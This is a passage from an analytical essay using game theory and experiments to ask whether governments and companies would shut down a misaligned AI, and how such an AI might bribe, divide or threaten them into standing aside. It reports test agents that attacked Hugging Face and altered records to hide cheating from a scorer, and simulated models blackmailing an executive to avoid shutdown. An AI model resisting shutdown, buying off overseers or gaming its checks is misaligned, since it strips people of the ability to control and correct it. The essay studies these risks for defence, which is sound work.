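So a holder that only just passes Olson's test can't be relied on to act if there are others like it. Suppose five companies could each prevent a takeover, and each, like the $965 billion company in the earlier calculation, would act alone if it thought the chance of a takeover was above about 1%. If they all thought a takeover was 2% likely, there would be a 44% chance that none of them acted. If they thought it was 10% likely, there would still be a 6% chance. Free riding is therefore most dangerous when holders take the threat only half seriously, and it almost stops being a problem when everyone recognises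 that survival is at stake. If acting cost a thousandth of the benefit, all five would fail to act in about one emergency in 5,600.

The game also has *N* other solutions. In each, one particular holder is certain to act and the rest, knowing this, do nothing. The AI is always stopped, and only one holder bears the burden of acting. But the holders need some way to settle who that will be, and each would prefer it to be someone else.

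### Volunteers in the laboratory

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested the theory with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people, who played for money over 20 rounds. As the theory predicts, each person volunteered less often in larger groups. However, groups in which nobody volunteered became rarer as size increased, while the theory predicts they should become more common.

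Goeree and his co-authors explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices. A person may volunteer out of kindness, boredom or a misreading of the rules, and a larger group has more people who might. If everyone had a one-in-ten chance of volunteering whatever the payoffs, nobody would volunteer in 81% of pairs but only 28% of groups of twelve.

Anita Kopányi-Peuker's *Yes, I'll do it* (2018) tested much larger groups. The 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia made the choice once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everybody in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid €5 in some groups and €8 in others. For the one group of 103 with the €5 cost, the formula gives each person less than a 1% chance of volunteering, and the group about an even chance of having no volunteer. But 21% volunteered, around twenty more people than the group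 needed. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer.

The groups of three did much worse. At a cost of €5, 31% of their members volunteered, very close to the theory's prediction, and a third of the groups got nothing. At €8, 59% of the groups got nothing. The holders of the power to stop an AI probably number closer to three than to 103, so they can rely much less on somebody volunteering by chance.

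Some people also seem to want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to all but one member of each group. Any of the others could give up a small sum, $1 or $4, so that the member without $10 ended up with as much as the giver. People had 30 seconds to volunteer, and could choose in advance to volunteer at the first or the last possible moment. Someone who would be just as happy for another person to pay has no reason to rush, so Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo counted those who chose the first moment as people who wanted to do it themselves.

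When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, 22% of people were of this kind. The share rose to 36% when the experimenters were going to announce who had paid. When helping cost $4, the share was 15% when helping was anonymous and 19% when helpers would be named. When only one person could help, about 40% refused to give up $4 and about 20% refused to give up $1.

If each person had a 15% chance of being this eager, a crowd of a hundred would almost certainly include at least one eager person, but a group of five holders would include none 44% of the time. A shutdown is also a very expensive way to help. Whoever ordered one would certainly be known for it, but might not get much credit, because it is hard to prove a danger that never materialised.

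*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports a field experiment in which more than 2,000 online workers volunteered as readily in large teams as in small ones. They volunteered more when they expected their co-workers to, even though extra volunteers added no benefit. If holders behaved this way, one that began preparing a shutdown would encourage the others to act instead of giving them an excuse to wait. This would be most useful when several holders had to act.

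#### When one volunteer would pay less

Holders would also differ in how much they lose by carrying out a shutdown, and the theory makes the strange prediction that those with more to lose are more likely to act. Diekmann's later example is of three people watching someone drown, only one of whom can swim. The mathematics implies that the non-swimmers should be the ones to jump in, because each person's chance of acting has to keep the others undecided. Suppose that by carrying out a shutdown, one holder would lose a tenth of what it is worth and another would lose half. The holder who would lose half is undecided only if the other acts half the time, and the holder who would lose a tenth is undecided only if the other acts 90% of the time.

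In an experiment, people who could volunteer at lower cost did so more often, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, ran a game in which each player gained 80 cents if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost some players 20 cents and others 60. In a pair with one player of each kind, the theory predicts that the low-cost player will volunteer 25% of the time and the high-cost player 75%. When both players knew the costs, the low-cost player volunteered 92% of the time and the high-cost player 16%. In groups of six with mixed costs, low-cost players volunteered 53% of the time and high-cost players 6.5%.

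The players settled who should act without talking to one another, because one of them would lose the least by acting. A shutdown is therefore more likely if one holder would clearly lose the least from it and the others know this. In June 2026 the US government was in that position, since it could leave most of the loss to Anthropic. In a crisis involving several countries, it might not be obvious which holder would lose the least, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own losses.

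Some holders might also wait too long to act. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups found one, and about two-thirds of those did so at the last moment. Waiting is reasonable when participants can see a clock, but holders watching a misaligned AI would not know when their last moment was.

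### Olson's warnings about privileged groups

Even when someone acts, Olson expected privileged groups to provide too little of the shared good and their largest member to pay for most of it. Monitoring AI systems for signs of misalignment is a good example because a group can buy more or less of it. Suppose each unit of monitoring costs 10, and the first unit is worth 12, 5 and 3 to three holders. The second unit is worth three-quarters as much to each, or 9, 3.75 and 2.25. The largest holder buys only the first unit, since the second is worth just 9 to it. But the second unit would be worth 15 to the three holders together. The largest holder gets 60% of the benefit and pays the entire cost.

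Olson and Richard Zeckhauser tested this idea on NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). An alliance that deters an attack protects every member, including those that spend little on their armies. Olson and Zeckhauser found that larger members tended to spend a larger share of their national income on defence. Later economists, notably Todd Sandler, found that this pattern weakened after the 1960s. They attributed this mainly to NATO depending less on the American nuclear deterrent, which protected every member, and more on conventional forces. Because a country could also use conventional forces for its own purposes, smaller members had more reason to spend money on them.

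The NATO evidence therefore supports Olson's argument best where the benefit is common to all. A company has a private reason to do some monitoring of its own models, because this protects its reputation and customers. It has less reason to publish its methods or to look for another company's escaped model. National budgets are also an imperfect test of the argument, because a large country may spend heavily on defence for reasons unrelated to its allies.

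Reuben and Riedl isolated the effect in a laboratory experiment (*Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, 2008). They put 81 people into groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, everyone had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common fund. In ordinary groups, each token in the fund returned half a token to every member, so each member would earn the most by giving nothing. In privileged groups, one randomly chosen member received one and a half tokens for every token in the fund. That member would earn the most by giving everything, whatever the others did.

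Olson was right on both counts. The privileged groups gave an average of 26 out of a possible 60 tokens per round, and the ordinary groups gave 13. The member who gained most gave 17 of the 26, and the other two gave about 4.5 each, hardly more than people gave in the ordinary groups.

The favoured member also gave less than was in their own interest, which Olson's theory doesn't predict. Holding back a token cost that member half a token and cost the group more. Reuben and Riedl found that favoured members tended to give less after rounds in which the other two had given little, as if to punish them. A large holder might similarly refuse to protect everyone out of resentment, though it would lose much more by doing so if its own survival were at risk.

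Reuben and Riedl then let players punish free riders by paying one token to take three away from another player. Contributions rose from 13 to 47 tokens in the ordinary groups, but only from 26 to 37 in the privileged groups. With punishment, the privileged groups no longer contributed more than the ordinary ones, although the gap between them was small enough that it could have been chance.

Punishment worked badly because the players no longer agreed about what was fair. The favoured members punished the others without much regard to how much each had given. The others sometimes punished the favoured member just for being favoured, especially in early rounds. After being punished, complete free riders raised their contributions only about half as much as they did in the ordinary groups. So if the United States pressed smaller countries to pay for AI monitoring, they might reply that the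 United States should pay because it stood to gain the most.

These results apply to goods that grow with each contribution. Reuben and Riedl note that, in theory, a privileged group should largely avoid underprovision when only the best single effort counts. A shutdown that any one holder can carry out is such a case. But a holder must first notice the danger and know what to switch off, and both depend on work that groups tend to underfund.

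### The Robot Insurgency exercises

A holder willing to act may also not know which danger it faces. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises on this problem that the RAND Corporation ran in 2025. Players took the parts of the senior officials on the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, who advise the President in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

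Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of whom RAND classed as principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Government experience varied widely between groups. Only two of the 14 players in the first group had it, compared with all 11 in the fourth.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

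All four groups spent the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, because each answer called for a different response. If it was China, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it. The players thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China while also asking it to cooperate closely.

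A government in this position has good reason to wait. Suppose the right response is worth 10, the wrong one loses 10, and the government thinks the enemy is 60% likely to be a rogue AI and 40% likely to be China. Acting at once on the likelier answer is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If a week's investigation would settle the question but reduce the payoff by 3, waiting is worth 7, and the government would have to be more than 85% sure before acting at once was better. If the delay reduced the payoff by 9, acting at once would be better, even with a 40% chance of choosing the wrong enemy. An AI that spreads quickly makes waiting more harmful without making the evidence clearer.

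The players did find some "no-regret" options, their term for measures that made sense whoever was to blame. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles, and isolate data centres that might be compromised. Isolating data centres is close to shutting them down, so a government could take much of the action it would need against an AI even if it was unsure who the attacker was. Fear of further attacks also made the players more willing to accept disruptive measures.

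The players were less confident that they could carry out these measures. All four groups doubted that the United States could shut down its robots, vehicles and industrial control systems on a large scale, or that it knew which ones to shut down. The government would need cooperation from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were foreign. Some players wanted off-switches physically built into the machines. The players had no list of the infrastructure most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

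In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise any of this. All four wanted a private line to the Chinese government set up before a crisis.

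Players in two groups disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy machines that could be turned against people. Some thought the danger might justify it, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

These exercises did not test free riding directly, because the players represented only one government and nobody played China or an AI company. RAND found that the players' choices depended on attribution, but that is partly a product of the scenario, which was designed to make attribution difficult at first and then certain. The more telling results are that experienced officials could not reconcile the two responses and that every group doubted it could carry out a shutdown.

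### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

Attribution took about as long in a real case, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's own investigation.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The activity that led up to the attack began |
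| July 8 | The main part of the attack began |
| July 11–13 | The attack reached its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI said so publicly |

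OpenAI could have stopped the agents more easily than anyone else, since they were running in its own tests, and only OpenAI could have stopped them before they reached Hugging Face. But it did not know they were attacking anyone. Its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, even though about 700 agents eventually joined in. The victim made the attack public, and OpenAI first responded by asking whether it was a victim too.

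OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It has since increased its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and tool use, and says it can now detect and stop unsafe tests faster. Some of the agents had altered records of their activity to hide their cheating from the test's automated scorer, so OpenAI could not have relied on those records alone.

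No holder here was leaving the work to another. The volunteer's dilemma assumes that everyone can see the danger, and Olson's test assumes that a member knows what the good is worth. OpenAI had no decision to make until July 19, eleven days after the main attack began. If the agents had been trying to spread and survive, those eleven days might have been long enough that shutting them down would have required many companies instead of one.

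The case shows less about what OpenAI would have done with an earlier warning. Its agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the company would have lost very little by stopping them. It also didn't have to persuade a foreign government or a competitor. A holder facing a much larger loss would have more reason to treat an early signal as a false alarm.

### Deciding in advance who acts

Months before the RAND exercises were published, another RAND team found no agreed point at which anyone should act on a loss of control, meaning a case in which human oversight fails to restrain an autonomous AI (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). The team found no consensus on which abilities could lead to such a case or on the best warning signs. AI companies' safety frameworks did not agree on when to escalate a problem,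 and there were no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response.

Detection depended mainly on developers, who tested their models before release and monitored them afterwards. Outsiders did little checking. Somani and colleagues warned that a model might behave differently in tests than in use, and that modified copies of an open model might go unmonitored. If an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed, containment might no longer work.

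They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also wanted governments to track computing power and consider requiring companies to report incidents, and developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures. Most of this would cost little compared with a shutdown. These measures would also help with the volunteer's dilemma, since five holders who all believe a threshold has been crossed are much less likely to wait than five who are each 20% sure.

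Reporting rules are useful only if they require companies to report quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days, which seems long compared with the July intrusion, when OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to discover that it was responsible. A deadline also has no effect until the company notices that it has something to report.

Even if holders agree on a threshold, they still have to decide who should act when an AI crosses it. Naming one holder in advance would settle this, because that holder could no longer expect anyone else to act. The Act would do so within the United States by giving the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. But if everyone else relied on that official, a single mistake or successful threat could leave the AI running.

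A list of backups would reduce that risk but bring back some of the waiting. Suppose three holders each get a day, in turn, to shut down the AI. The one who does it loses 10, and every holder loses 3 for each day of delay. The third holder would act because nobody comes after it. The second would therefore rather lose 3 by waiting a day than lose 10 by acting, and the first would rather lose 6 by waiting two days. The shutdown would come on the third day, even if the danger was clear on the first. A penalty of more than 4 for missing one's turn would make the first holder act at once.

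OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts removes the need for a volunteer, because staff who do nothing are breaking it. This works inside one company, which can discipline its own staff. Governments would need a treaty to bind one another in the same way, and would have to decide beforehand whose alarms required a response.

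## Whether a few holders are easier to divide than many

Holders who wait for one another to act can leave a misaligned AI running even if it does nothing to encourage them. The AI could also pay them to wait. The price would depend partly on the number of holders, but much more on whether each believed its own choice made a difference.

### The price of five holders

Suppose that each of five holders would lose 100 if the AI survived and nothing if it were shut down, and that they all believe the AI's offers.

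If any one of the five holders can stop the AI alone, the AI has to buy off all five. Even after four have sold, the fifth can still end the danger, so that holder will not accept less than 100. Each of the five is pivotal in this way, so the total price is 500.

If all five have to act, the AI needs only one seller. A holder that is sure the other four will refuse would want 100, since selling would bring about its own loss. But a holder that expects somebody else to sell will lose the 100 anyway and might as well take the money. Suspicion alone can therefore bring the price close to zero before anybody has taken a bribe. If a holder thinks each of the other four has a 20% chance of selling, the chance that none of them will is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so it would sell for anything above 41. If it thought each had an even chance, it would accept a little over 6.

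If three of the five have to act, the AI needs three sellers. They would cost 300 if each expected exactly two others to sell, because each one's sale would then decide the outcome. They would cost almost nothing if each expected at least three others to sell.

| Holders who must act | Sellers the AI needs | Price if every seller is pivotal | Price if each expects enough others to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
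| Any one | 5 | 500 | Cannot happen |
| Two | 4 | 400 | Near zero |
| Three | 3 | 300 | Near zero |
| Four | 2 | 200 | Near zero |
| All five | 1 | 100 | Near zero |

An AI that could not afford 500 might offer smaller bribes and hope that every holder accepted. Giving a holder 10 for doing nothing has the same effect as charging it 10 for acting, so the formula for the volunteer's dilemma also covers bribes. If the AI offered 10 to each holder, there would be a 5.6% chance that all five took the money, each hoping that another would refuse. The chance would be 42% at 50 each and 88% at 90 each. An AI that expected to be shut down anyway might think even a 5.6% chance was worth the bribes.

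If any one holder could stop the AI, it would want each to think that another was about to act. But if stopping it took several holders, it would want each to think that the others had already sold. Holders could expose either lie by talking to each other.

Members of Olson's latent group free ride because one person's contribution does not change the outcome, and they can sell their cooperation cheaply for the same reason. If an AI needs only a thousand workers and a million people could do the work, one person's refusal will not matter, and an ordinary wage is enough of a bribe. The AI would not have to tell its workers that it was buying their cooperation.

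Under the same rule, a larger group costs more in total, but each member sells for less. Suppose the AI needs more than half of the holders, and each holder thinks every other is as likely to sell as to refuse. With five holders, the chance that the other four split evenly is 37.5%, so each would sell for 37.5 and the necessary three would cost about 113. With 101 holders, the chance that the other hundred split evenly is about 8%, so each would sell for about 8 and the necessary 51 would cost about 406. The second group is about twenty times larger but costs less than four times as much. Five holders who could each stop the AI alone would cost 500, which is more than the AI would pay for a majority of the 101.

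### Contracts that shut out a rival

Economists worked out much of this in a dispute about monopolies. A monopolist sometimes pays customers to sign contracts promising not to buy from anyone else. In 1956 Aaron Director and Edward Levi, of the Chicago school of economics, argued that a monopolist could not profit from doing this merely to keep out a rival. High prices cost each customer more than the monopolist gains from that customer, so the monopolist could not afford to compensate customers for signing.

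Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, showed that this holds if a single free customer is enough to bring the rival into the market. Any customer can then save all the others by refusing, as in an any-one shutdown, and none will sign without full compensation. But suppose there are 100 customers and the rival needs 15 of them to cover its costs. The monopolist then needs to sign only 86. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so all of them may sign for almost nothing, even though they would be better off if they all refused. Refusing together is also stable, since nobody wants to be the only one to sign.

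In the terms used for a shutdown, 15 of 100 holders must act, so the AI needs 100 − 15 + 1 = 86 sellers.

The monopolist can do even better by approaching customers one at a time. In an example from Rasmusen and his co-authors, the monopoly earns 10 from each of 100 customers and costs each of them 14, and keeping the rival out takes 90 signatures. Paying 90 customers in full would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 the monopoly is worth. Suppose the monopolist has already spent 980 on signing 70 customers. It would then pay another 280 for 20 of the remaining 30, because success would bring it a further 300. The next ten customers know that if they refuse, the monopolist will pay the last twenty instead, so they may as well sign for nothing. The same reasoning then applies to the ten after them, so the monopolist gets its 90 signatures for 980 and ends up 20 ahead.

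In 2000 Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected parts of this analysis. Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, explain the combined theory with two buyers, where a rival can enter only if both refuse the monopolist's exclusive contract. If the monopolist has to offer both the same terms, it can keep the rival out only if the buyers fail to coordinate. If it can offer different terms, it can always keep the rival out by paying one buyer more than that buyer would lose by signing, and paying the other nothing. If it approaches them in turn, it should hardly have to pay anyone, because the first buyer knows that the monopolist would respond to a refusal by making the second an offer it would accept, and so the first accepts almost anything.

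Shulman's AI relies on the same reasoning when it warns each government that another will accept if it refuses. The warning lets the AI offer less only if it needs just one government to accept. If it needed all of them, a government told that the rest had agreed would learn that it was the last obstacle and would demand more.

Rivalry between buyers can also protect them. Chiara Fumagalli and Massimo Motta found in 2006 that the monopolist's contracts work only when its customers compete weakly with one another. Suppose the customers are shops competing for the same shoppers, and one shop's orders are enough to bring in a cheaper supplier. A shop that refuses to sign gets cheaper stock and takes business from those that signed, so none signs. Similarly, a government that could stop the AI without help might be glad to see its rivals tie themselves to an AI that was about to fail. But if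 stopping it took several governments and the others had sold, a government would gain nothing by refusing, and rivalry would push it to sell too.

### Bribes that are almost never paid

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes a still cheaper method. A property developer wants to buy a green space that belongs to three neighbours and build on it. The sale needs two of their votes, and all three would lose by it. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for voting yes, and promises to cover that neighbour's whole loss if the vote turns out to be decisive. Each is then better off voting yes whatever the others do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the land for three pennies.

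An AI could try this on five holders when three of them must act to stop it. It would promise each holder 1 for standing aside and another 100 if that proved decisive. The table shows what one holder would end up with.

| Other holders who stand aside | Result if this holder acts | Result if it stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 (the others stop the AI) | 1 |
| Two | 0 (its action stops the AI) | −100 + 101 = 1 |
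| Three or four | −100 (the AI survives anyway) | −99 |

Standing aside is better by 1 in every row. If all five holders stand aside, the AI pays 5 in total, and the holders lose 500 between them. Agreeing beforehand to refuse would not help them, because each would still gain by breaking the agreement. Dal Bó showed that the method works on a group of any size and under any rule that does not require the briber to win over everyone. In an any-one shutdown the AI must win over everyone, so every holder that stood aside would be decisive and the AI would owe 505.

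In the version of the paper published three years later, Dal Bó called the briber's ability to reward decisive votes differently from other votes a key condition. A briber who can offer only a flat sum per vote must fully compensate a majority, which for the five holders brings the price back to 300. An AI would also need to know afterwards what each holder had done, which should be easy with data centres because they are either running or not.

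The AI would also have to pay more if standing aside hurt a holder regardless of the result. Dal Bó gives the example of a legislator whose constituents can see how they voted. If each of the five holders would lose 20 through prosecution or disgrace for taking an AI's offer, the AI would have to compensate all five, raising its total payment from 5 to about 105. A law against accepting payment from an AI could therefore be useful even if the penalty was much smaller than the harm, provided that somebody would still be there to enforce it.

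Dal Bó's committee can protect itself by voting, after it has heard the offers, to require everyone's consent. That vote has to be secret, or the briber could buy it too. If the holders had such a rule, any one of the five could order a shutdown once somebody reported a bribe, instead of the usual three. The rule would probably have to be built into the chips' licences or the holders' emergency powers long before it was needed. It would also bring back the risk of needless shutdowns, and a false report of a bribe would be an easy way to cause one.

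*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) found that even a briber who cannot pay extra for decisive votes can save money by buying more votes than necessary. In the paper's model, the briber knows only the range of each member's possible losses. Suppose each of the five holders' losses is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If the AI made offers to only three holders and wanted to be certain of all three, it would have to pay each of them 100.

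Now suppose it makes the same offer to all five, and each holder sells if its loss is below some cut-off *v*, written as a fraction of 100. A holder is decisive if exactly two of the other four sell, which has a probability of 6*v*²(1 − *v*)². A holder right at the cut-off therefore expects selling to cost it

*v* × 6*v*²(1 − *v*)²

which is never more than about 0.21, whatever *v* is. So if the AI offers each holder 21, there is no cut-off at which the less willing holders would want to refuse. All five sell, for a total of 105 instead of 300. Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that the cheapest plan always involves bribing at least about 50% more members than the briber needs, or the whole committee if it is too small for that, and that the number rises as the members' possible losses vary more widely. They also found that the total cost rises less than in proportion as a committee and its voting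 threshold grow together, which fits the comparison of 5 holders with 101.

*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier paper on the same subject, discusses Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader convicted in 1964 of trying to bribe jurors. According to an informer's testimony, Hoffa tried to convince jurors that the jury already belonged to him. A conviction needs all twelve jurors, so a jury is like a shutdown that needs everyone, and a juror who believes another will hold out has little reason to refuse the money. But the informer's testimony exposed the scheme. The more people an AI approached to make each of them feel unimportant, the more people could report it.

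### How people responded in experiments

The theory implies that a clever briber can nearly always divide a group, often for almost nothing. In laboratory experiments, people have been harder to divide than the theory implies.

Boone, Müller and Suetens recruited 198 students in Copenhagen in 2010 and put them in groups of one seller and two buyers for twenty rounds, with new partners each round. If both buyers refused the seller's offer, each earned 500 points. If either accepted, each earned 165 plus any payment they had accepted. The seller earned up to 500 if either buyer accepted and 50 if both refused. The buyers were like two holders who must both act to stop an AI, and each stood to lose 335 points, before any payment, if either accepted.

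| How the seller made offers | Seller succeeded | Average total paid when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both at once | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers, both at once | 59% | 254 |
| One after the other, first offer public | 81% | 248 |
| One after the other, first offer secret | 74% | 261 |

Approaching the buyers in turn worked best, as the theory predicts, but sellers still had to pay substantial amounts. Buyers approached first nearly always turned down offers of 35 or less, and the average offer to them was about 184, more than half of what they stood to lose. When a first buyer refused, most sellers then offered the second buyer more than 335, enough to make accepting the better choice. Between a quarter and a third of those second buyers still refused, so the first buyer benefited from having refused.

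Sellers who tried the textbook method, offering one buyer more than 335 and the other next to nothing, made an average profit of 119. Those who made any other pair of offers averaged 183, and those among them who made two middling offers, which left the buyers unsure of each other, averaged 208. This is discouraging for holders, because it suggests that sellers gained more from buyers' uncertainty about each other than from a single generous bribe. But the stakes were small, with students earning about €19 each. A minister might be less willing than a student to turn down a good offer on principle, or more willing if accepting it meant treason.

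In another paper called *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) tested what happens when buyers can talk before they decide. When the seller had to make everyone the same offer, talking made the buyers less likely to accept, and the seller had to offer more. When the buyers could talk but the seller could make them different offers, the seller succeeded more often than with equal offers and tried to divide them more often. Talking therefore helps holders most against an AI that has to treat them alike, which an AI bargaining in private would not have to do.

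Private bargaining may have a weakness, though. In the working-paper version, Landeo and Spier report that secret offers reduced the seller's power to shut out a rival at a profit. A buyer who can't see the other offers can't be sure that anyone else has accepted. Boone and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in the seller's success when it made secret offers to both buyers at once. An AI could try to remove a holder's doubt by showing proof that another had accepted, but the holder could then publish that proof.

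A follow-up by Landeo and Spier (2012), *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a player as the would-be rival, who could communicate with the buyers. This helped the buyers refuse together. In a shutdown, somebody who needed the holders to stand firm, such as an international body with no machines of its own, might help them in the same way.

*An experimental study of exclusive contracts* (Smith, 2011) is the most direct test of whether a few holders are easier to divide than many. It varied the number of buyers in the market and found no significant effect on how often the seller succeeded. The seller succeeded less often when it needed to sign up a larger fraction of the buyers, and when the buyers could talk to each other. This agrees with the table of prices for five holders, in which the rule for stopping the AI matters more than the size of the group. But laboratory markets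 are all small, so the result is little evidence about a group of millions.

### Watching the few and talking among them

These models leave out the AI's advantages over a small group. It could study the few decision-makers closely and approach them in private. If it could read their messages, it would also notice when one of them was preparing to act.

Being few also makes it easier for the holders to protect themselves. Five leaders can meet in a room without electronic devices, which matters if the AI has broken into their communications. They can agree to report every offer the AI makes, and each can check what the others say they have received. They can station inspectors in one another's data centres. A million workers would need a large organisation to do any of this, and the AI could watch or infiltrate it.

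Five holders could also outbid the AI. In an every-one shutdown, if one of them is about to sell for 100, the other four stand to lose 400 between them, so they would gain by paying that holder anything up to 400 to stay loyal. The AI would then have to offer more than 500 to win the holder over, as much as it would need for all five in an any-one shutdown. Dal Bó pointed out more generally that voters who can sign binding contracts with one another can make bribery as expensive as they like, and suggested that political parties partly serve this purpose. But the signers must be rich, and someone must enforce the contracts. Governments have plenty of money, but no court can reliably make one government pay another.

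Raising that 400 is itself a collective action problem, because each of the four would prefer the other three to pay. Four governments could quickly negotiate how to share the cost, but thousands of companies probably could not. Holders might also threaten to sell in order to collect money from the others. An agreement to punish sellers would prevent this, though the AI might offer to protect sellers from punishment.

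A small group seems harder to divide than a large one if its members trust each other enough to compare offers, and easier if they do not. The United States and China would probably find it hard to share what they knew about a rogue AI, partly because doing so might reveal how they had learned it. Two allied governments, or two companies under the same regulator, would find it much easier.

### Whether holders would believe an AI

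All these prices assume that the holders trust the AI to pay. In the economists' models, courts or reputation make the monopolist and the developer keep their promises. Dal Bó justified the assumption with the example of a large company that deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for keeping its promises. An AI attempting a takeover would probably make its most important promises only once, so it would have less reason to protect such a reputation.

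If a holder thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI will keep its word, a promise of 1,000 is worth 100 to it. Buying five pivotal holders that each want 100 would then take promises totaling at least 5,000. An AI that expected to control most of the world's resources might promise that much, but the promise would be worth nothing to a holder that expected to die. Distrust matters far less when nobody is pivotal. A holder that would sell for 1 needs a promise of only 10, and if it expects the AI to win anyway, it loses nothing by selling, even if the AI breaks its word.

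The method in which bribes are almost never paid depends on holders trusting the AI's promise to cover a decisive holder's full loss. Holders can easily believe they will get the penny for standing aside, but at 10% trust, a promise of 101 is worth about 10, and a holder that might be decisive would refuse. The holders would also never see the AI keep such a promise, because it never has to pay the large sum when the method works.

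Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that bargains between AI systems and humans would be especially hard to trust. He bases this on the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always some division that both would prefer to war. Suppose they are fighting over something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by going to war. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any deal that gives each of them more than 40. They fight anyway if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep to a deal.

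Goldstein expects both problems to be severe. AI abilities are difficult to measure, and AI systems may analyse the same information quite differently from humans. They may also grow stronger quickly and in sudden jumps. In the example, an AI that later had a 90% chance of winning could expect 80 from fighting, so an even split of the 100 would no longer satisfy it. People who foresaw this would have little reason to accept the even split. Goldstein also thinks the two sides would lack "focal points", the obvious limits that enemies tend to respect without negotiating, such as borders or the safety of civilians. An AI might have no territory or civilians of its own to protect in return.

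Goldstein is writing about peace between AI systems and humanity in general, but growing power is an even bigger problem for an AI that wants to bribe a few holders. It wants them to stand aside so that it can become too strong to stop, and then it will no longer need the holders it promised to reward. Its best argument is that it would give up little by keeping its word, as Shulman pointed out, and a holder could believe that without thinking the AI is honest.

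Misjudging the AI's strength could make holders easier to buy off as well as harder. A government that overestimated the AI might conclude that resistance was hopeless and accept very little, while one that underestimated it might refuse an offer it would otherwise have taken. Goldstein's proposals to measure AI abilities better and to cap their growth would help with both errors. He also suggests giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions or territory of their own. If that made their promises easier to trust, peace would be easier to negotiate, but holders would also be more likely to believe an AI that offered them a bribe.

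An AI could avoid much of the problem by keeping its side of the deal first. A government that already has a working chip design or a rival's stolen secrets doesn't need to trust the AI to deliver them. The AI then has to trust the government, which could take them and shut it down anyway. Delivering in stages would limit what either could lose, since the AI could stop delivering and the government could still shut it down. But the AI would gain strength during the arrangement, and at some point the government would no longer be able to shut it down and the AI would have no reason to keep delivering. A government that foresaw this would want the early deliveries to make up for the whole loss, while one that thought it could always pull out next month might never do so.

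Threats need less trust than promises of later reward, because the AI can prove that it is able to do much of what it threatens. It can shut down a hospital's computers for an hour or send a minister a copy of their private messages. The victim still has to believe that the AI would do worse, which is plausible if the AI would lose little by doing so. A threat also includes a promise to spare a victim who complies, and someone who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. But a person facing ruin tomorrow may not think that far ahead. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an executive who was about to switch them off, though the scenarios were contrived and the developers have since replaced those models.

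Threats are also particularly effective against small groups. The AI would only have to frighten the few people who could give the order, rather than find something a whole country wanted. Holders could reduce this danger by letting any one of several people in each government or company give the order. The AI would then face an any-one rule again within that organisation, and would have to bribe or intimidate all of them.

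### Qin and its six rivals

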